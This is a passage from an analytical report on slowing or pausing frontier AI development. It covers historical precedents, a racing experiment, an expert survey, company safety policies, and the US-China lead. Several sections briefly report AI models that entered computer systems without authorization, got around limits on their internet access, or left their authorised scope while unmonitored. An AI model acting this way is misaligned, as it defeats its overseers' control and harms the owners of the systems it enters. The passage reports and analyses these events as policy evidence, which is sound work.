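Harrison replies that the long run can be very long. If Japan could hold out for centuries, a delay of ten years is not absurd. He also doubts that electricity is a good guide to AI, because individual inventors developed many of the earlier technologies, whereas a few very large companies build frontier models. A government can find and regulate a few companies more easily than thousands of inventors, but those companies have much more money to resist regulation.

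The most damaging objection, which AI Impacts admits is the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, is that people may not have wanted the technologies very much. An earlier Covid vaccine could have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, for example, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling one two months sooner. AI Impacts cannot say whether the incentive in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The objection is strong for supersonic flight and cloning, which few people were ready to pay for, but much weaker for nuclear weapons and for CFCs, which companies were already selling worldwide.

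Some of the pauses were also short. The one on recombinant DNA lasted seven months and delayed little commercial work. But a short pause can still be useful. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that the first few years of a pause in AI would be the most valuable because researchers could do the easiest safety work then. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

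Restraint can also be a mistake. Grace notes that the United States banned human trials of vaccines against a common type of streptococcus for about 30 years, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her examples support the claim that societies can hold back a technology, though societies may choose the wrong one.

### How AI compares

AI resembles recombinant DNA in that many experts have warned of a catastrophe before one has happened. Discoveries about how to train AI more efficiently are also hard for outsiders to detect, as are experiments in a private laboratory. The comparison fails when it comes to demand for the technology, because Berg was asking for patience from scientists who mostly worked at universities, while AI companies have investors to repay and huge contracts for computing power. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have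 been the 2010s, when universities still dominated the research.

Asilomar offers a way to end a pause, which most treaties lack. Finke looked at eight agreements or groups of agreements on weapons and the environment, and none set conditions for lifting the restrictions once the danger had passed. That mattered little for CFCs, since nobody needed them again, but it would matter for AI because most people who want a pause also want AI's benefits eventually. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for lifting them.

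Cloning resembles AI only in being hard to check. A secret clinic could escape notice, as a secret AI project could, but very few people would pay for cloning. Supersonic flight is an even weaker precedent for restraining AI. A large data centre is hard to hide, as a sonic boom is, but AI Impacts points out that a centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. Concorde also never had many passengers, and they had a good alternative.

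CFCs are a closer match to AI in demand and detection. Companies sell AI all over the world, and a few firms dominate the supply of AI chips, much as a few chemical companies dominated the supply of CFCs. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan that would use this concentration by gathering all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracking new chips from the factory.

The plan would also let people keep using existing models, which would partly replace more powerful ones. Someone who uses AI to draft letters might hardly notice the difference, but a company that hoped to automate its research, or an army that feared falling behind, would lose what it wanted. Carlsmith discusses a proposal to rely on narrower AI tools that lack either generality or autonomy, and expects them to replace less of the value than their supporters hope.

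Small breaches of a ban may also matter more for AI than for CFCs. The illegal CFC emissions in China did limited damage because the harm depends on the total amount in the air. If one powerful AI system could threaten everyone, a ban that stopped 99% of such systems might still fail.

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent to AI in how much governments want them, and inspectors can track the physical ingredients of both. But chips are only part of what makes AI capable. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders paused, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in about 27 months, or 3.3 halvings. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments,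 though AI that does research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident in a pause of a few years, but not in one that lasted decades.

The history of non-proliferation also looks less encouraging because it mainly restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, some of which had a powerful ally to protect them. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind the two leaders, the United States and China, and nobody can offer either of them a similar guarantee. The 1963 test ban is a better precedent because it bound the leading powers, but they accepted it knowing that they could keep testing underground.

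AI also has not caused a harm as visible as Hiroshima or the hole in the ozone layer. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents alarmed people in the industry, but most people did not see or feel any damage from them. In the 1950s, by contrast, parents knew there was fallout in their children's milk.

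## Do developers take more risk when they fear falling behind?

People who blame competition for the lack of restraint expect a developer to take more risk when a rival threatens to overtake it. More hopeful observers think companies will stop on their own once the danger is clear enough. The racing models cannot settle this because they rest on assumptions about how firms make decisions, not on observations. The available evidence comes from an experiment, a survey of experts, and what the companies have promised and done since 2025.

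### A race between pairs of strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing each other to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

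Players also earned a little in every round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 token, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race. If she had chosen Unsafe in every round, her chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group, and it was proportionally lower if she had chosen it less often. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

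The table shows how many tokens a player could expect from a nine-round race, calculated from these rules.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, her rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| The player always chooses Safe, her rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

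When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Safe do far better than two who always choose Unsafe. But a player can beat an always-Safe rival by choosing Unsafe just once, which adds little risk. When the maximum risk is 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so players have no reason to want mutual restraint.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their taste for gambling made no detectable difference.

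The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which is significantly more in a simple comparison. But 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe choices is not significant in an analysis that accounts for nationality, age, sex and the pairing of players.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

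The findings that support the competition view come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. Such findings are less reliable than successful predictions, because anyone who looks for enough patterns in a dataset will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the most detailed analysis, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice is 0.607, so that choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by e^0.607, or about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

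That figure applies only to players who had just chosen Safe themselves. The table gives the multiplier for both kinds of player in three of the analyses.

| Analysis | Player had just chosen Safe | Player had just chosen Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Most detailed analysis | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Simpler analysis, which assumes one effect for everyone | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Analysis planned in advance | 1.3 | 1.8 |

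The planned analysis gives the smallest effects, and its figure of 1.3 narrowly misses conventional statistical significance. It allows each pair to have its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, so it mostly measures how players responded from one round to the next. It may therefore understate a rival's influence, because if two players pushed each other into choosing Unsafe early on and then kept choosing it, the analysis would treat this as the pair's general tendency.

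Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

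The rules also make a player's position hard to interpret. Since choosing Unsafe is the only way to gain on the other player, the leader has always chosen it more often. Comparing leaders with followers therefore partly means comparing bold people with careful ones.

In addition, only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without risk and earn 1.4 extra tokens a round. An AI company that is behind would still be taking a risk, because its system could cause a disaster even if a competitor's system is better.

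Every player also had a rival. Testing whether competition makes people take more risk would have required a comparison group in which each player developed the technology alone.

### What two pounds can show about a company

The prize was £2, and nobody could earn a bonus of more than £5. Even with so little to gain, ordinary people tended to match a rival's risky choices, which shows that this behaviour does not require greedy investors, hostile governments or unusually reckless people. This makes it more plausible that executives do the same, especially since Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win a contest or when the winner got most of the prize.

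The experiment cannot show how strong the effect is in companies. Losing £2 matters little to a player, but an executive who approves a dangerous system could face lawsuits and lose her job. Companies also have lawyers, safety staff and boards who can object to a decision, whereas each player decided alone and had two minutes per choice.

The harm in the game also fell only on the player who took the risk. Much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on strangers, so a company might be less careful than the players were. But some people who would risk their own £2 would not risk other people's lives. Researchers could test which effect is larger by running the race again with a setback that takes money from bystanders.

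After every round, players also saw what their rival had chosen. AI companies see each other's products but usually not each other's safety tests, so a company may react to what it imagines its rivals are doing. The experiment did not examine that situation.

### What experts expect competition to do

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the group's anonymous answers and reasons. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

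One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before. They rated its severity at an average of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of the 24 risks. If companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the experts expected the chance of catastrophe to fall by about ten percentage points, to 7%, which was among the largest falls for any risk. These experts therefore did not think competition made disaster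 inevitable.

These estimates may be too high, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Just 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues also note that, in long-range forecasting studies, subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do. The 16.6% chance of "catastrophe" covers a loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths, which would be far worse. The survey also did not specify what the "pragmatic" efforts would be, so experts may have imagined different policies.

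The survey also measured experts' beliefs about competition rather than its effects. Han helped conceive the race experiment and is one of the Delphi study's many authors, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The experts' written comments show more clearly why they disagree. One expected companies to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was probable, and compared them with car makers and chemical companies. Another thought that developers could easily calm the race, because none of them wants an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. This expert suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company that would set minimum safety standards and check that everyone met them.

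### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' own safety policies give better evidence about how competition affects them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company will do as its models become more capable of helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. At the "High" level of danger, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has decided what those safeguards should be.

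The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's public announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes this provision as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

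There is a sensible argument for such a clause. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60%. Attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards inconvenience its customers without protecting many people.

But by the same reasoning, OpenAI could lower its figure from 99% to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. If every careful company did this, the least careful one would determine how careful the rest were. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent that, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

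The framework also leaves OpenAI much freedom in other ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach when it later explained how it would follow new Californian and European rules.

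With version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This condition greatly reduces how often a pause could happen. If two companies are level and both follow the rule, neither has to stop. If one is six months ahead, it can pause until most of its lead is gone. The rule therefore offers the least protection when the race is closest, which is when the racing models predict the most danger.

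Competition must be at least part of the reason Anthropic rewrote its policy, since the new condition is about competitors. But Anthropic may have had other reasons too. A company can find that its old rules are impractical, and an honest statement of what it will do is more useful than a pledge it would break under pressure.

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their rules before either had disclosed a serious accident. The documents show that both companies wanted the freedom to respond to rivals, but not that either has used it to release something it would otherwise have held back.

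### The pauses of 2026

Starting in July 2026, several companies discovered that their models had entered computer systems without authorization. Some of these companies then stopped work without any agreement with their rivals.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also suspended many projects involving Astra, its next major model, until they could meet a stricter security standard. Anthropic, which had found similar problems, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

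Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September that his company had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Such a delay is weaker evidence than a pause in training, because companies often release products late and a chief executive can choose the most flattering explanation.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a model in training found a way around the limits on its internet access. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier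 AI risk* that it had held the model back and said its new safety requirements would slow releases.

These episodes show that companies will sometimes pause alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in July that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. He was wrong about short pauses, including his own employer's, but he may still be right about long ones. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, so they would have delayed it by less than a month even if they had stopped all of its progress, which they did not. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing models while it held back the new one.

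The first pause also tested the rule on Critical models in OpenAI's framework. In August the company thought Astra might have reached that level and suspended some, but not all, of its work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI had restarted its largest training run, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

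An advance commitment does not restrain a company very much if the company can interpret and rewrite it while a finished product is waiting to be released. OpenAI did slow down, strengthen its safeguards and limit access to the model's most dangerous abilities, which can be read as evidence that such commitments work. But it was rewriting the framework during those same weeks, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

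OpenAI's account of its mistakes somewhat supports the competition view. The company admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It then required its most capable training runs to use a new kind of monitoring that takes about 20% more computing power. With the same computing power, a company using this monitoring can do only about 83% as much training. A developer that fears falling behind has an obvious reason to avoid that reduction. But a company without rivals might also skip the monitoring to save money, so OpenAI's omission does not prove that competition was the cause.

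### Why a company might stop after an accident but not before

A company can respond to its rivals when it makes promises and still stop after an accident, even if it cares no more or less about the public than before. Suppose a one-month pause would cost a company $1 billion and prevent an accident that would cost it $5 billion and other people $60 billion.

Before anything has gone wrong, the company thinks the chance of this accident is 2%. Pausing would save it $100 million on average, which is too little to justify the pause, so it carries on. If it also counted the harm to other people, the average saving would be $1.3 billion, and the pause would be worthwhile.

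Then a smaller accident happens, and the company realises that the chance of a serious one is 30%. Pausing would now save the company $1.5 billion on average, so it pauses, even though it still ignores the harm to everyone else.

A pause costs more when a close rival can use it to take customers. If those losses raised the cost of the month's pause to $2 billion, the company would carry on even after the smaller accident. On these assumptions, companies will pause after accidents that others can trace to them, but only briefly, and less readily when the race is close.

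The pauses of 2026 fit this prediction well. Most of them followed incidents that the companies had to explain to victims, customers and officials, and the known ones lasted days or weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work around the same time, which made each less likely to fall behind the other.

The prediction is less reassuring about harms that nobody can trace to one company, such as job losses or a gradual increase in fraud. It also offers little reassurance about a very large accident with no smaller ones before it to learn from.

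### Amodei's essay and the pledges that followed

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the American president soon dismissed. It proposed three measures:

- outside evaluators who would work inside each AI company
- coordination between companies on how fast to develop AI
- cooperation between governments around the world.

Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whether or not anyone else did. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to anything.

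The pledges follow the same pattern as the companies' safety policies. Evaluators may embarrass a company or find problems that delay a release, but having them does not by itself slow development. Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to promise this much on their own. Neither promised to develop AI more slowly even if its rivals did not slow down, although that was the essay's main aim.

Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's decision to delay Muse. If companies can be relied on to hold back dangerous models by themselves, a common rule would add little. But Meta's decision doesn't show that a company would delay a model when doing so might mean losing the race.

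OpenAI took almost the opposite view on 30 November, when it proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. Developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with evidence that they could monitor their systems. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), says the company wanted to prevent competition from pushing developers into excessive risks and to avoid putting cautious companies at a commercial disadvantage. Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and that these limits could rise as safety improved.

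OpenAI also pointed out that it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. That gives it a commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone, so the proposal is better evidence that OpenAI finds restraint damaging when its rivals do not share it than that the company is public-spirited. OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing human control of the future, and it asked other leading developers to adopt the same principle. Like the executives' statements in Davos, this requires little sacrifice until the company has to act on it.

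### What would settle the disagreement

Competition seems to weaken promises about dangers that have not yet appeared, but a company that has just caused harm may stop regardless of what its rivals are doing. It remains uncertain how a company would behave if it faced a serious danger and a close rival but had not yet had an accident.

The most informative case would be a developer whose tests show that a new model is dangerous while a rival is about to overtake the company and no recent incident has damaged its reputation. If the company held the model back for many months and lost its position, that would be strong evidence against the competition view. Releasing the model with weaker safeguards and citing the rival would strongly support the view. OpenAI's framework requires the company to announce publicly when it lowers its safeguards because of a rival, so outsiders should be able to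 tell if OpenAI does this.

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this case so far. OpenAI held it back because of internal tests, and nobody has reported that it harmed anyone outside the company. But other OpenAI models had caused incidents only weeks earlier, and another incident would have been especially damaging.

Researchers could also study ordinary releases. If companies had to report how long they tested each model and which tests they skipped, researchers could check whether testing gets shorter just after a rival releases something better. Companies also get faster at testing with practice, and researchers could account for this by comparing a company that has just lost its lead with others that released models in the same month but had not just lost a lead. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be well placed to collect these records.

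## How much innovation, and how much of a lead, would restraint cost?

Companies that test their models for longer, and governments that require them to, give something up. Opponents expect restraint to prevent some inventions, end the American lead over China, and deprive customers of services they would have paid for. Researchers have tried to measure or model each of these losses.

### Whether regulation reduces innovation

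In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to follow many extra labour rules. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used that threshold to test whether regulation discourages invention. If it does, a firm with 45 employees should hesitate to develop a product that would make it grow past 50. When demand in their export markets rose, firms just below the threshold increased their patenting less than other firms did. Using a model fitted to these data, the researchers estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by a little over 5%, about as much as a 2.5% tax on profits would. Most of the lost inventions were minor, because a firm with a major one had good reason to grow anyway.

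An AI law that applied only above a certain size could have a similar effect on developers just below that size. But if the law covered only frontier models, most AI companies would be too far below the threshold to be affected.

The European Union's data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018, seems to have done more damage. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. They estimate that, in the long run, users lose about a third of the benefit they would have had from apps, not counting any gains from better privacy.

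Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. They found in a 2018 working paper that the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones. Such a comparison can exaggerate the loss if investors moved their money from one side to the other. Suppose each side had 100 deals a month and ten moved from Europe to America. Europe would then have 90 and America 110, a relative fall of 18%, although the total had not changed. A government worried about falling behind a rival would still count investment that moves abroad as a loss.

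Regulation can also encourage innovation. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to invent better methods, and that the savings can cover some or all of the cost of compliance. Abiri cites their article and a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to cleaner technologies. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016), one of the better tests, compared firms that needed carbon permits under the EU's carbon market with similar firms that did not. The regulated firms produced up to 10% more low-carbon inventions, and no fewer inventions of other kinds.

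This supports the modest version of Porter's claim, that rules can change what firms invent, but it does not show that the inventions covered the cost of complying with the rules. Abiri goes further and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but both companies also benefited from subsidies.

None of these studies is about AI, and the comparison is awkward because a limit on frontier models is meant to prevent some innovation. A count of models that were never built would include the dangerous ones as losses. The carbon market suggests a more useful question, which is whether developers would put the same effort into safer systems. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, but they don't measure the effect. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while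 building the ability to regulate well later.

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary safety rules would cause little delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years of progress. At that rate, the monitoring that OpenAI adopted after its accidents, which takes about 20% more computing power, would cause a one-time delay of one to two months. This estimate does not cover a long pause, whose effect depends on how far ahead the United States is.

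### How far behind China is

Most estimates put Chinese models about half a year behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found an average gap of seven months in data through December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

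The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. He thinks Chinese labs may be training their models for the public tests, perhaps unintentionally. An American government study found a similar gap. Release dates can also hide part of the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to Epoch AI's figure because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

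Some reports make the gap sound much smaller. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, drew praise in June 2026 for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as an agent. The Next Web (2026) cites a Stanford report in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, with scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on a public leaderboard. That percentage means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink it to 1.6% without any change in the models. On the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons. It doesn't measure how many months the Chinese lab needs to catch up.

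By late 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models may have been growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it could reach nine months, because the American government had made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad and American labs had made their models harder to copy.

### How much China gains by following

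All of these figures apply to a China that can learn from American models. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to learn from, so they might slow down too. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding in another's slipstream. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs closely.

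The best-known way to follow a leading developer is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same article describes an experiment that shows why labs do this. A small model scored 14.6% on a mathematics test before it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, and 45.8% afterward.

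According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation works better for some skills than for others. A lab that lacks its own training methods in an area can improve very quickly by distillation. Chinese labs also wait for training data and practice environments to become cheaper, rebuild methods that American labs have shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

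ChinaTalk's figure of 13 months comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese labs. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, it estimates that this advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about six and a half of those months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

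These estimates rest on thin evidence, including a few published experiments by DeepSeek. A critic could also reply that Chinese labs have talent of their own. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, by one count of papers at a leading conference, and Chinese labs have made important discoveries about efficiency. ChinaTalk answers that American labs use those discoveries too and can run many more experiments.

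### Limits on inputs and delays in release

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. A government could limit what labs put into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. Or it could let them keep developing but make them hold each new model back longer for testing.

Limits on computing power shorten the lead less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three months. The table shows what would happen if the American labs gave up some of their advantage. The last column assumes that copying always lets rivals make up half of the lead, as the institute estimates it does now.

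| American computing power compared with China's | Lead if China copied nothing | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

Halving American computing power would therefore shorten the actual lead by less than two months, while a 90% cut would eliminate nearly all of the lead. The losses could be larger if the limit lasted for years, since labs also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods, and missed discoveries add up. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

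Delaying releases works differently because American labs keep improving their models in private. Suppose Chinese labs match every American release seven months later, and American labs start holding back each new model for six months.

| Months since the delays began | Lead of the newest American release | Lead of the best unreleased American model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 1 month | 7 months |
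| 13 | 7 months | 13 months |

For the first six months, Chinese labs are still catching up with older releases while the Americans publish nothing, so China appears about to win. The Chinese labs then have nothing new to copy for six months. After 13 months, the public gap is back to its original size and the hidden gap has nearly doubled. Holding models back for longer would not widen the hidden gap much if Chinese labs can stay 13 months behind on their own. The example is simpler than reality, but it fits ChinaTalk's view that delays would probably preserve the true lead and might increase it. It also suggests that a government would have to ignore alarming headlines about China catching up during the first months of a delay.

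Delaying releases does little about dangers inside the labs, though. It doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, and the model that got around OpenAI's internet limits in September 2026 was still in training. Delays also cost the labs revenue. ChinaTalk argues that this money would not necessarily go to Chinese companies, and according to 80,000 Hours, the six leading ones together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But the Chinese model GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much to run as Anthropic's Fable 5, so customers who couldn't get the newest American model might well try it.

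### Whether the lead is large enough to spend

The best argument against relying on these estimates is that American labs are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If these defences keep working, China should fall further behind, giving the United States more time. But Chinese labs would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less. Supporters of a slowdown therefore can't fully count on both a larger lead and China slowing down too.

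The defences may not last. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign accounts. Labs can hide a model's reasoning, but users can still see the code it writes and the steps it took. A Chinese lab can run the code to check that it works and then train on it. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so China may be closest behind in the most dangerous area.

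China could also pool its chips. The AI Futures Project points out that both countries now divide their chips among many companies and uses. If four Chinese labs with equal shares combined them in one project, it would have four times as much computing power as any of them has now. At a little over three months per doubling, this would be worth about six and a half months, as much as the current gap. The American government could respond by merging its own labs' projects, but it might not do so quickly during a slowdown.

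Being cut off might even help China in the long run. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he said copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but rarely overtake Claude. If other labs followed his example, they would lose time at first and perhaps become stronger rivals later.

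People who agree on the size of the American lead can still disagree about how to use it. David Sacks put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Others would use several of those months for safety work. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they accepted a slowdown, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing to China has made any lead seem too small. If she is right, better estimates of the lead will change few minds unless politicians first say how large a lead would be enough.

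### Four proposals for slowing the frontier

The AI Futures Project thinks the lead is worth spending. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts it at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The second figure is larger because China would have to make the last advances without anyone to follow. The group suggests four measures, from the simplest to the most demanding:

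- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months old, for AI research
- a cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors.

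Under the second measure, companies would have to publish their safety research. Otherwise they could label almost any work as safety research, and an inspector would struggle to prove them wrong. If they had to share the results with rivals, they would have little reason to use that computing power to get ahead.

The group likes the fourth measure best, because it slows companies only when they are dangerous and rewards them for choosing safer designs. It is also the easiest to abuse. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a firm it disliked. The suggested cap is very loose compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

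By these estimates, a slowdown in one country can gain only about a year. The group would let American companies speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. It also argues that racing may not protect the lead, since American labs could not stop a determined government from stealing their models. Spending a year on better security might leave the United States further ahead than spending it on faster development.

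### Keeping both a risk limit and a deadline

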